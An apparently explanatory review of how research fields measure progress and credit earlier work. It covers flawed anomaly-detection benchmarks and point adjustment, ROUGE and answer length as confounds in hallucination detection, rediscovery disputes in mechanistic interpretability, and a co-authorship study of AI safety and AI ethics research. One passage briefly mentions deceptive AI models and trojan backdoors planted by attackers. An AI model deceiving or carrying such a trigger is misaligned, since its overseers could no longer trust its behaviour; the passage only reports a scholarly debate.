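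This makes disagreements visible, but Liu and colleagues' definition doesn't cover every earlier one as neatly as they suggest. Summarisation researchers count a true fact in a summary as a hallucination if the source document doesn't contain it. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, that fact would be "unknown" unless the researchers add a rule that anything the document omits is false. The definition also excludes most hedged answers, because "X is likely true" is hard to prove false. It would therefore put the hallucination rate of the 100 answers at 25%, the same as the narrow definition.

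Researchers could make their results comparable without agreeing on any of these definitions if they published the counts behind each rate. If a paper reports 60 right answers, 25 confidently wrong ones and 15 wrong but hedged ones, a reader can calculate the hallucination rate with or without the hedged errors. A reader can't do this if the paper reports only that the model "hallucinated 25% of the time", because that figure leaves out the 15 hedged errors.

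## Were reported gains in anomaly and hallucination detection real?

Even when researchers agree on what they want to detect, a flawed test can make their methods seem to improve. This happened in anomaly detection for *time series*, or measurements ordered in time, such as a patient's blood pressure or the load on a server. A similar problem later appeared in hallucination detection.

### Tests that one line of code could pass

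Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined four popular collections of test data that researchers were using to test increasingly elaborate deep-learning methods. The collections came from Yahoo, NASA, the company Numenta and the research group behind the OmniAnomaly method. Wu and Keogh found that most of the time series had at least one of four flaws.

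Many of the time series used to test anomaly detectors were too easy. Wu and Keogh showed that a single line of code could find the anomalies in 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86%), for example by flagging any unusually large jump between neighbouring values. They searched for settings that worked on each series, so their one-liners can't be used as detectors on new data. But if such a simple rule can separate the anomalies, a complex method's success on the same series is weak evidence that the complexity helps.

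The labels were also unreliable. In a well-known dataset of New York taxi rides, the labels mark five anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a large street protest. Flagging the protest would count as a false alarm.

The other two flaws were unrealistic amounts of anomalous data and anomalies that cluster near the end of a series. In some NASA series, one long anomaly fills more than half of the test data. The clustering probably arises because many systems run until they fail, and it gives a program that always flags the last point a good chance of being right.

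Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which each series has exactly one anomaly. They wrote to hundreds of research groups asking for data and received none.

### Point adjustment

Better data would not have fixed the scoring. Researchers usually grade these detectors by *F1*, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged points that are really anomalous) with *recall* (the share of anomalous points that the detector flags):

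F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

From 2018, many papers applied a rule called *point adjustment* before calculating F1. If a detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the rule gives it credit for the whole stretch. The rationale is that one alarm is enough to lead a human operator to the rest of the anomaly (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023, *Navigating the Metric Maze*).

Suppose a series has 10,000 points, including one anomaly of 1,000 points, and a detector flags 1% of all points at random. On average, it flags 10 points inside the anomaly and 90 outside. Its precision is 10/100, its recall is 10/1,000, and its F1 is about 0.02.

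The chance that it misses the anomaly completely is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Point adjustment will therefore almost certainly count all 1,000 anomalous points as detected. This raises the detector's precision to 1,000/1,090, its recall to 1, and its F1 to about 0.96.

The operator's point of view justifies the higher recall, but not the higher precision, since the operator still has to deal with 90 false alarms for every 10 useful ones. Several alternative rules avoid the problem:

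| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 0.92 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Calculate precision first, then adjust | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Adjust only if the detector flags at least 20% of the stretch | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Count the anomaly and each false alarm as one event | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |

Point adjustment raises scores most when anomalies are long. If the 1,000 anomalous points came in 100 separate stretches of 10, the random detector would hit only about one stretch in ten, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.16.

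Siwon Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed mathematically and by experiment that random scores could match or beat the best published methods under this rule. They proposed the fourth rule in the table, which has an adjustable required percentage.

### Simple methods on the same data

*Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared seven published methods, six of them based on deep learning, with simple alternatives. The best simple alternative used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique that finds the main patterns in how a set of sensors normally vary together. The detector flags readings that those patterns reproduce badly.

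The table gives F1 with and without point adjustment for data from a water-treatment plant (SWaT), a water-distribution system (WADI, using 112 sensors) and a group of servers (SMD). GDN and Anomaly Transformer are two of the deep methods.

| Method | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, plain | WADI, adjusted | WADI, plain | SMD, adjusted | SMD, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.907 | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.080 |
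| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.817 | 0.503 | 0.923 | 0.426 |
| GDN | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.571 | 0.929 | 0.526 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.655 | 0.921 | 0.572 |

With adjustment, random flags beat every real method on both water datasets. Without it, PCA beat all seven published methods on all three datasets.

Sarfraz and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate each of several deep ones. The imitations detected anomalies about as well as the originals (on SWaT, the imitation of GDN scored 0.808 and GDN itself 0.810), so anything else the deep models had learned helped little with this task.

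These results leave open whether deep learning can help, because the datasets also have problems. Keogh told Sarfraz and colleagues that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark. PCA's advantage was also less clear on single-sensor data, where an established method that looks for unusual stretches beat it on two of four blood-pressure recordings and lost on the other two.

Some researchers who had built deep detectors reached similar conclusions. Audibert and colleagues introduced USAD, one of the seven methods, in 2020 and questioned the need for deep learning two years later. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), partly from the laboratory that made OmniAnomaly, acknowledges that point adjustment inflates scores and counts each anomaly as one event instead. But Sarfraz and colleagues found that almost all recent deep-learning papers still used point adjustment, often without saying so clearly.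 Their examples include papers from leading conferences in 2023, well after the warning.

### Which time-series gains survived?

Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, built a larger benchmark called TSB-AD, with 1,070 series from 40 datasets. Its main measure is VUS-PR, which averages precision over different levels of recall and allows for small errors in timing. Higher values are better, and random anomaly scores produce a very low value when anomalies are rare. According to *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025), the benchmark's first results again favoured classical methods and simple neural networks over complex ones.

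*LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt, 2026) lists the leading scores on the benchmark's single-sensor series. A model pretrained on large collections of other time series scores highest, at 0.59. The best neural network without such pretraining scores 0.45, the best statistical method on the public leaderboard 0.44, and a version of PCA 0.42. Pretraining has since produced a real gain on a test that does not reward random flags, and this gain is much larger than the one from neural networks alone.

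Simple methods compete well even with the pretrained models. Attia El Hili and colleagues calculated up to ten ordinary statistics, such as the standard deviation, for each short window of a series, and flagged windows whose values were far from the series' median. This method scored 0.529, higher than most of the pretrained models they list, though it needed some labelled examples from each domain to choose which statistics to use.

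None of the ten statistics measured the average level of the readings, so the detector could not pick up anomalies in which a signal only shifted up or down. When language models were shown example plots and wrote extra statistics, the score rose to 0.588, matching the leading method.

The new measures need testing too, and until recently most of the evidence for them came from the people who had proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the replacements independently by giving them random scores on the 250 series of the UCR archive. He counted how often these came within 10% of the best of six real detectors. With one random attempt per series, this was rare under every replacement. Taking the best of 41 attempts gave very different results:

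| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (rewards flags near an anomaly) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Each series contains only one anomaly, so a random score may happen to be high there and get a high AUROC, and with enough attempts one will. Precision stays low even then, because normal points vastly outnumber anomalous ones.

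Lyu compares this to researchers who run a method several times and report only the best run. Luck can raise scores more in his test, because it picks the best attempt separately for each series. When a researcher picks one run for the whole benchmark, much of the luck averages out over 250 series.

Practice seems to be changing. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026), which adapts pretrained models to anomaly detection, uses VUS-PR as its main measure on the grounds that point adjustment inflates scores.

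### Hallucination detectors and word overlap

To test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many papers have used *ROUGE*, a measure of word overlap designed to grade summaries. The common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and a reference answer, then calculates an F1 score from its length. Papers typically count an answer as a hallucination if this score is below 0.3.

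Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". One of the reply's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.29. The rule counts this correct reply as a hallucination, as it would any correct reply of six or more words when the reference is a single word. It also counts the wrong answer "Treaty of Ghent" as correct when the reference is "Treaty of Paris", because two of the three words match and F1 is 0.67.

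*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this matters. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from three public collections (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD). A larger language model, GPT-4o mini, also judged whether each answer was correct, and refusals counted as hallucinations.

Three people then checked 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. (One passage in the paper says ROUGE has high precision, but the abstract and figures show the opposite.) The sample deliberately included cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so it probably makes ROUGE look worse than it is on typical answers.

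The table shows how well six detectors separated right answers from wrong ones under each set of labels. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the three collections.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
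| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, so it is closely related to the softmax baseline. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy checks whether repeated answers differ in meaning. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet analyse the model's internal activity.

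When the judge rather than ROUGE supplied the labels, all six detectors did worse on Mistral, but three did slightly or clearly better on Llama. ROUGE didn't inflate every result, but it changed which method looked best. EigenScore beat semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE labels and lost to it on both with the judge's labels, so a paper that relied on ROUGE could have reported an advance where there was none.

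Perplexity's AUROC with Mistral on NQ-Open fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 31%. Even so, the method lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

The gap between the two sets of labels shrank when the prompt included five example answers, which encouraged the models to match the format of the reference answers. No detector then lost more than about 4% on Llama, but losses on Mistral still ranged from 2% for semantic entropy to 20% for perplexity.

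### Answer length as a detector

ROUGE tends to label long answers as hallucinations, so a detector that responds mainly to length will score well against ROUGE labels. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

Length also carries some real information, because answers that the judge marked wrong tended to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* tested three length measures against the judge's labels, with example answers in the prompt:

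| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

On Mistral, average length beat every established detector except semantic entropy. Variation in length narrowly beat EigenScore on Llama but was the worst of the six on Mistral, so picking the better length measure after seeing the results makes length look stronger than it is. According to the paper's introduction, length can match or exceed semantic entropy. It did on individual question sets, but semantic entropy had the higher average on both models. Its lead over the best length measure was only about 0.02, a small gain for a method that requires generating several answers and comparing their meanings.

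*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested length again the following year, using 15,408 responses from six models to three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays. Response length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782, and 0.908 for one model.

Much of that came from mixing different kinds of question. Yes-or-no questions produced short responses, about a third of which contained a hallucination, while requests for a diagnosis mostly produced long responses, which nearly always contained one. When each kind was scored separately, the AUROC was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for open-ended descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions, slightly worse than guessing. A longer response also has more chances to include an error, and Wang and Li count a response as hallucinated if it contains even one. Length may therefore help a hospital decide which reports to check first, but it can't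 show which statement in a report is false.

### Did later researchers know about the earlier warnings?

Researchers in both fields used scoring rules that could reward a detector for something other than detection. Tests with random flags exposed this problem in time-series anomaly detection, and tests with answer length exposed a similar one in hallucination detection.

The time-series critics built on each other's work. Siwon Kim and colleagues cite Wu and Keogh, and Sarfraz and colleagues cite both. *The Illusion of Progress* cites no time-series work, although Wu and Keogh's full title ends with "Creating the Illusion of Progress".

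This is evidence of fragmentation, but probably not of much wasted work. A study of point adjustment could not have shown that ROUGE mislabels long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* cites more relevant warnings from its own field, including a 2022 study of measures of factual consistency and a 2023 comparison in which simple baselines did well. Hallucination researchers could still have learned from the time-series papers to run a trivial detector through a new test before trusting the scores.

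Wang and Li's omission is closer to duplicated work. They present the link between length and hallucination as a discovery and do not cite *The Illusion of Progress*, which had reported it nine months earlier. Their study still contributes by covering medical images and separating the results by type of question. That separation reveals limits of length as a detector that a reader of only the earlier paper would have missed.

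## Did mechanistic interpretability rediscover earlier work?

Missing citations have caused public disputes in *interpretability*, the study of what AI models have learned and how that produces their behaviour. Since 2020, a growing number of researchers who study the internal workings of models have called their work *mechanistic interpretability*. Others, who had been studying the internal workings of language models for years, complained that the newcomers were presenting old methods and findings as new.

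*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a detailed history of the dispute. Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, so they write from one side, though they discussed the paper with leading members of the other side.

### Two communities

The older community is part of natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. By 2016, its members were publishing studies of what neural networks had learned about grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at the field's main conference.

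The newer community started in computer vision. At the time, interpretability research on images relied mostly on *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer, and several studies had cast doubt on them. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to set his group's approach apart. He and his colleagues at OpenAI tried to work out what individual neurons did and how they connected into *circuits*, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Some of them later moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models in 2021. Their approach was new in computer vision, but NLP researchers had been pursuing similar goals for about five years.

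Many people joined the newer community from outside NLP, or even from outside machine learning, because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. The ACL's old preprint rules, which it has since changed, also discouraged outsiders from submitting to its conferences.

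### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. It can mean research that explains a model's behaviour through causes inside the model, any research on a model's internals, any interpretability research from the newer community, or all interpretability research. The table applies these meanings to four imaginary studies.

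| Study | Internal causes | Any internals | Newer community | All interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An NLP group changes a neuron and measures the effect on the output | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An NLP group finds that a layer's activity is correlated with grammar | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A safety researcher lists the inputs that activate a neuron | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An NLP group studies only a model's answers | No | No | No | Yes |

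The strictest meaning includes the first study and excludes the third, while the community-based meaning does the opposite. This jingle fallacy has social consequences, because the label may reflect who the authors know, even though it seems to describe their method.

### Probing

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers called *activations*. To *probe* a layer, researchers collect its activations for many words and train a small classifier on them to predict some property of each word, such as whether it is a noun. If the classifier succeeds on new words, the activations contain information about that property.

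*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the popularity of probing to a series of papers that began in 2015. NLP researchers soon found its main weaknesses too. A probe may learn a property from its own training examples instead of reading it from the model. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but can also learn randomly assigned labels with 90% accuracy, the first result shows little about what the model has learned. In some early experiments, probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

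A model may also contain information that it never uses. Some NLP researchers tested for this by removing the information from the activations and measuring whether the model's predictions changed.

Mechanistic researchers later trained their own probes, for example to test whether a model represents a statement as true. In 2023 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked on social media that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised a new paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations, but complained that it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier complained in the survey he co-wrote that ideas did not cross between anomaly, open-set and OOD detection.

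The accusation of rediscovery is strongest for probing, because both the method and the debate about what it proves existed before mechanistic interpretability. The newer probes have some of the same weaknesses, including the lack of evidence that the model uses the information the probe finds. But using an old method to ask a new question does not duplicate earlier work, even if the researchers should have cited the method's inventors.

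The newer community also widely used the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's own final step to the activations of an earlier layer, which shows what word the model would predict if it stopped there. It needs no trained classifier, so there is no risk that one learns the task by itself. However, it leaves much of what causes the final prediction unexplained.

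### Activation patching

*Activation patching* directly tests whether an activation affects a model's output. Researchers run the model on one input, replace the activation with its value from a different input, and measure how the output changes.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this method to study gender bias, mainly in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio was 13.1.

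To find which parts of the model were responsible, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set one component to the value it had taken for "man". The component was either a neuron or an *attention head*, which moves information between words. If the ratio rose, that component carried some of the effect. Relatively few components carried much of the effect.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 stores facts. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", then restored one original activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered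 8.7 of those points.

They then changed the weights in one middle layer to give the model a different "fact". On a standard test, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, about the same as ordinary retraining (99.6%). On a harder test with false facts, their method carried the change over to rephrased prompts without disturbing unrelated facts, while the rival methods did only one or the other.

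Meng and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for patching, and Belinkov is an author of both papers, so they did not rediscover the method. The mistake came from *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a popular 2022 guide for newcomers by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher. It described activation patching as "a technique introduced in the ROME paper" (ROME is Meng and colleagues' editing method). The ROME paper's abstract may have added to the confusion, because it says that they "develop a causal intervention" and doesn't mention earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit both Vig and colleagues and another 2020 paper, by Atticus Geiger and others. They also point out that Nanda's guide counted patching, but not the ROME paper itself, as mechanistic.

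Nanda later corrected the credit in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024), which cites Vig and colleagues for activation patching. The paper also gives two other names for the technique, "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention", and Vig and colleagues had called their approach "causal mediation analysis". With at least four names for one technique, there was an obvious risk of the jangle fallacy, the assumption that things with different names are different.

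The newer community did develop the technique further. Zhang and Nanda tested how the results depend on the measure used and how the input is corrupted. Patching is slow on a large model because each activation needs its own run. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a faster approximation that estimates the effects of many patches together. It works fairly well for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for larger ones. Nanda recommends it for finding activations worth testing more rigorously.

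### Sparse coding

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, called *superposition*, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. *Sparse coding*, also called dictionary learning, rewrites a list of activations *x* as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

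Here each *d* is a pattern, each *a* is the strength of that pattern, and nearly all the strengths are zero. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns the patterns and calculates their strengths. In its basic form, it is trained to minimise

reconstruction error + λ × (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

The second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer patterns in use but makes the reconstruction less accurate. For a model with 768 activations per word, the dictionary might contain 20,000 patterns, with only 50 active for any one word. Researchers hope that each pattern will correspond to one concept a person can understand.

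The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is much older than mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1996 research by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, and also cite Andrew Ng's 2011 teaching notes on sparse autoencoders. In NLP, Anant Subramanian and colleagues published a method in 2018 for making word representations sparse and easier to interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe list six more NLP papers on sparse encoding from 2018 to 2023.

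In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere applied sparse autoencoders to the activations inside transformer language models, and by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters. Anthropic's 2023 report had "dictionary learning" in its title, so the researchers were openly using an established method. The accusation of rediscovery therefore fails for the method, and the increase in scale was a real advance. The researchers may still have overlooked the NLP papers, but one would have to check the report's references to find out.

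The older worries about interpreting neurons also apply to sparse autoencoders. Researchers still need resource-intensive causal tests to show that the model uses a learned pattern. Barez and colleagues add that some learned patterns never activate, some duplicate each other, and retraining from a different random start can produce different patterns.

### Casper's complaint

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made a broader accusation in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). He warned AI safety researchers against "reinventing, renaming, and repeating" work from outside their community. He had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects rather than read much of the literature. In an interpretability survey he co-wrote, safety researchers had produced a significant part of the work covered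 in only 4 of the 21 subsections.

One of Casper's examples was *program synthesis*, the automatic construction of programs. Explaining a network as an algorithm requires finding a program that behaves like the network, and he argued that program synthesis researchers already had tools for this. Another was superposition, which he considered a new name for what other researchers called *entanglement*. Those researchers had developed useful methods for separating entangled concepts, but in his view safety researchers had not. He also compared deception by AI models to *trojans*, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger with a particular input.

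Readers objected to all three examples. One thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for the overlap with program synthesis, which mechanistic research might not need. Another replied that detecting trojans wouldn't be enough to detect deception, which depends on a model's reasoning and may not make its behaviour look very different. A third asked whether any older paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's researchers and run very similar experiments. Casper answered that the separate vocabularies had caused redundant work and had confused people, including him. His answer supports his complaint about renaming, but it is weaker evidence that anyone had repeated an experiment.

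A reader who agreed with Casper suggested a more specific case. The safety organisation Redwood Research had developed *causal scrubbing*, which tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Geiger and colleagues had a similar method based on the theory of causal abstraction. Redwood's researchers replied that they knew that work well and thought causal scrubbing differed from it in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it in their post.

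They had earlier listed four differences between the methods. When someone compared the list with a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group, only one of the four remained. According to a later reply, the two methods still used different kinds of intervention. Both methods had been changing, so this looks more like two groups converging on similar ideas than one group repeating the other's finished work. A citation would still have made the comparison easier.

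### What the newer community brought

Saphra and Wiegreffe criticise the newer community but credit it with making interpretability popular. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, gave millions of dollars in grants. Since 2021, a training programme called MATS has also brought in many researchers from outside machine learning.

The newcomers also made discoveries. NLP researchers had already described individual attention heads with predictable roles, but Anthropic's researchers explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. If a model reads "ABABA", one head records which letter came before each position. A second, called an *induction head*, uses that record to find a letter that followed an earlier A, and so predicts B. This result excited NLP researchers, and some began studying circuits themselves.

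Mechanistic interpretability was popular enough to attract students and grants, which also gave NLP researchers a reason to adopt the name. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the shared name hides a division between the two communities that still leads them to duplicate research. They give examples of complaints about this duplication but don't estimate its extent.

### Have the communities joined since 2024?

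The two communities now share some venues. A 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, had organisers from both. In 2025 BlackboxNLP ran a shared task based on a mechanistic interpretability benchmark. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites both the benchmark and a submission to the shared task.

They have also written surveys together. Nanda, Casper and the NLP researcher Mor Geva co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey, Chughtai and others (2025). Geva and Saphra also worked with Barez and others on the 2026 survey, which begins its history of interpretability in 1969 and describes the once scattered communities as increasingly converging under one name. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) likewise conclude that the clash eventually led to productive dialogue.

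Other reviews cover a much shorter period. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) includes research from 2018 onwards and emphasises 2025 and 2026. That range covers the 2020 research on patching but not the first probing papers or the original research on sparse coding, although the review includes older foundational work where necessary.

Researchers still disagree about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter definition that requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, which would exclude a probing study with no causal test.

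Nobody seems to have measured how often the two communities cite each other. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted papers by keyword in the Web of Science database and found 23 publications from 2024 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They warn that keyword searches miss relevant papers that don't use the term and research published only on blogs.

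A citation count would have to include those papers and blog posts and assign each author to a community, which is becoming harder as more people work in both. The joint surveys and workshops show that prominent members of the two communities now collaborate, but they don't show whether the average new paper on probing cites the research from 2015 to 2019.

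## How separate are AI safety and AI ethics research?

AI safety and AI ethics are further apart than the two interpretability communities. AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety would cover much of this, but many people use "safety" more narrowly to mean keeping capable systems under control and preventing catastrophes. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took shape in the mid-2010s and draw on older research into technology ethics and safety engineering. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how, by 2023, they were often opposing camps whose members argued on social media, at conferences and through public wagers.

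### Selecting and labelling the papers

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure this divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers they should have excluded, while the ethics keywords caught 80% of the ethics papers but also 56% of those they should have excluded. The researchers therefore used a language model to classify whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic, based on its title and abstract, which cut 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

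Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords (2,874 papers), pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords (2,959), and mixed if it matched both (609, or 9.5%). They labelled each author in the same way, by combining the scores of that author's papers. Their main network contains the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of the papers, with a link between any two people who wrote at least one together.

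### A network of six people

Suppose six researchers form a chain, in which each has written a paper with the next:

Ana – Ben – Cho – Dev – Eva – Fay

The first three work on safety and the last three on ethics. *Homophily* is the share of links that join members of the same group. Four of the five links do, so homophily is 80%.

To judge whether 80% homophily is high, we need to compare it with a *null model*, a randomised version of the network that shows what chance would produce. One kind keeps the links and shuffles the labels. There are 20 ways to give three of the six people a safety label, and average homophily across them is 40%. Only the original arrangement and the one with every label swapped reach 80%. Another kind keeps each person's number of links but picks new partners at random.

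The *shortest path* between two people is the smallest number of links that connects them, which is one for Cho and Dev and five for Ana and Fay. Of the nine safety–ethics pairs, three (33%) are within two links. If the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, 60% would be on average, because nine of all 15 pairs are that close. So the two groups are further apart than they would be on average by chance.

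Cho and Dev look like indispensable bridges partly because they are in the middle of the chain. Every shortest path between the groups includes at least one of them, but if the group labels were shuffled, 87% of the paths between groups still would.

### Homophily among authors

Among the real authors, homophily was 83.1%. The published percentages imply that random pairing would give about 51%, so links between the fields were about a third as common as expected by chance.

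Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. This can't be right, because under their own labels a pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword and a pure ethics author has none with a safety keyword, so the two can never have written a paper together. Counting only pure authors would have given a homophily of 100%. The published figures for safety (73.5%), ethics (68.2%) and both together fit exactly if everyone in the count belongs to one of two sides, so the study seems to have assigned authors with a mixed record to one side or the other.

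Of the 4,564 authors who publish repeatedly on these subjects, 51% are mixed, 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics. Mixed authors have used both vocabularies, and their share is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fields are two closed camps. However, one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, and the safety list includes words as common as "testing" and "validation".

The method also builds in some homophily, because the same papers determine both the links and the labels. Suppose that every author has two papers, that co-authors share one of them, and that coin tosses decide each paper's field and break any ties in an author's label. Nobody prefers collaborators from their own field, but 62.5% of the links would still join people with the same label, compared with 50% if labels and links were independent. Shuffling the authors' labels, as Roytburg and Miller did, removes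 this effect from the null model and so exaggerates the gap between the real network and chance. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then relabel the authors. The real figure would probably still be higher than chance, but by less.

### Distances and bridges

The table shows the share of author pairs within a given number of steps, from the appendix to Roytburg and Miller's preprint.

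| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

They emphasise that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are that close, so an ethics researcher is more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics. The safety–ethics share is below the average of the two within-field groups mainly because safety researchers are so well connected to each other, and that difference is no longer statistically significant at seven steps.

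The chance figure is also puzzling. As in the chain of six, it should equal the share of *all* pairs within five steps, which is the average of the three columns weighted by their numbers of pairs. For groups the size of the two pure ones, that would be about 18.6%. The shuffle may have included the mixed authors, who probably have more papers and therefore more links. If so, the divide could account for a gap of under two percentage points instead of nearly five.

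The claim about bridges is the weakest. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.) The figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, where a few prolific people lie on most paths between any two groups, as Cho and Dev did.

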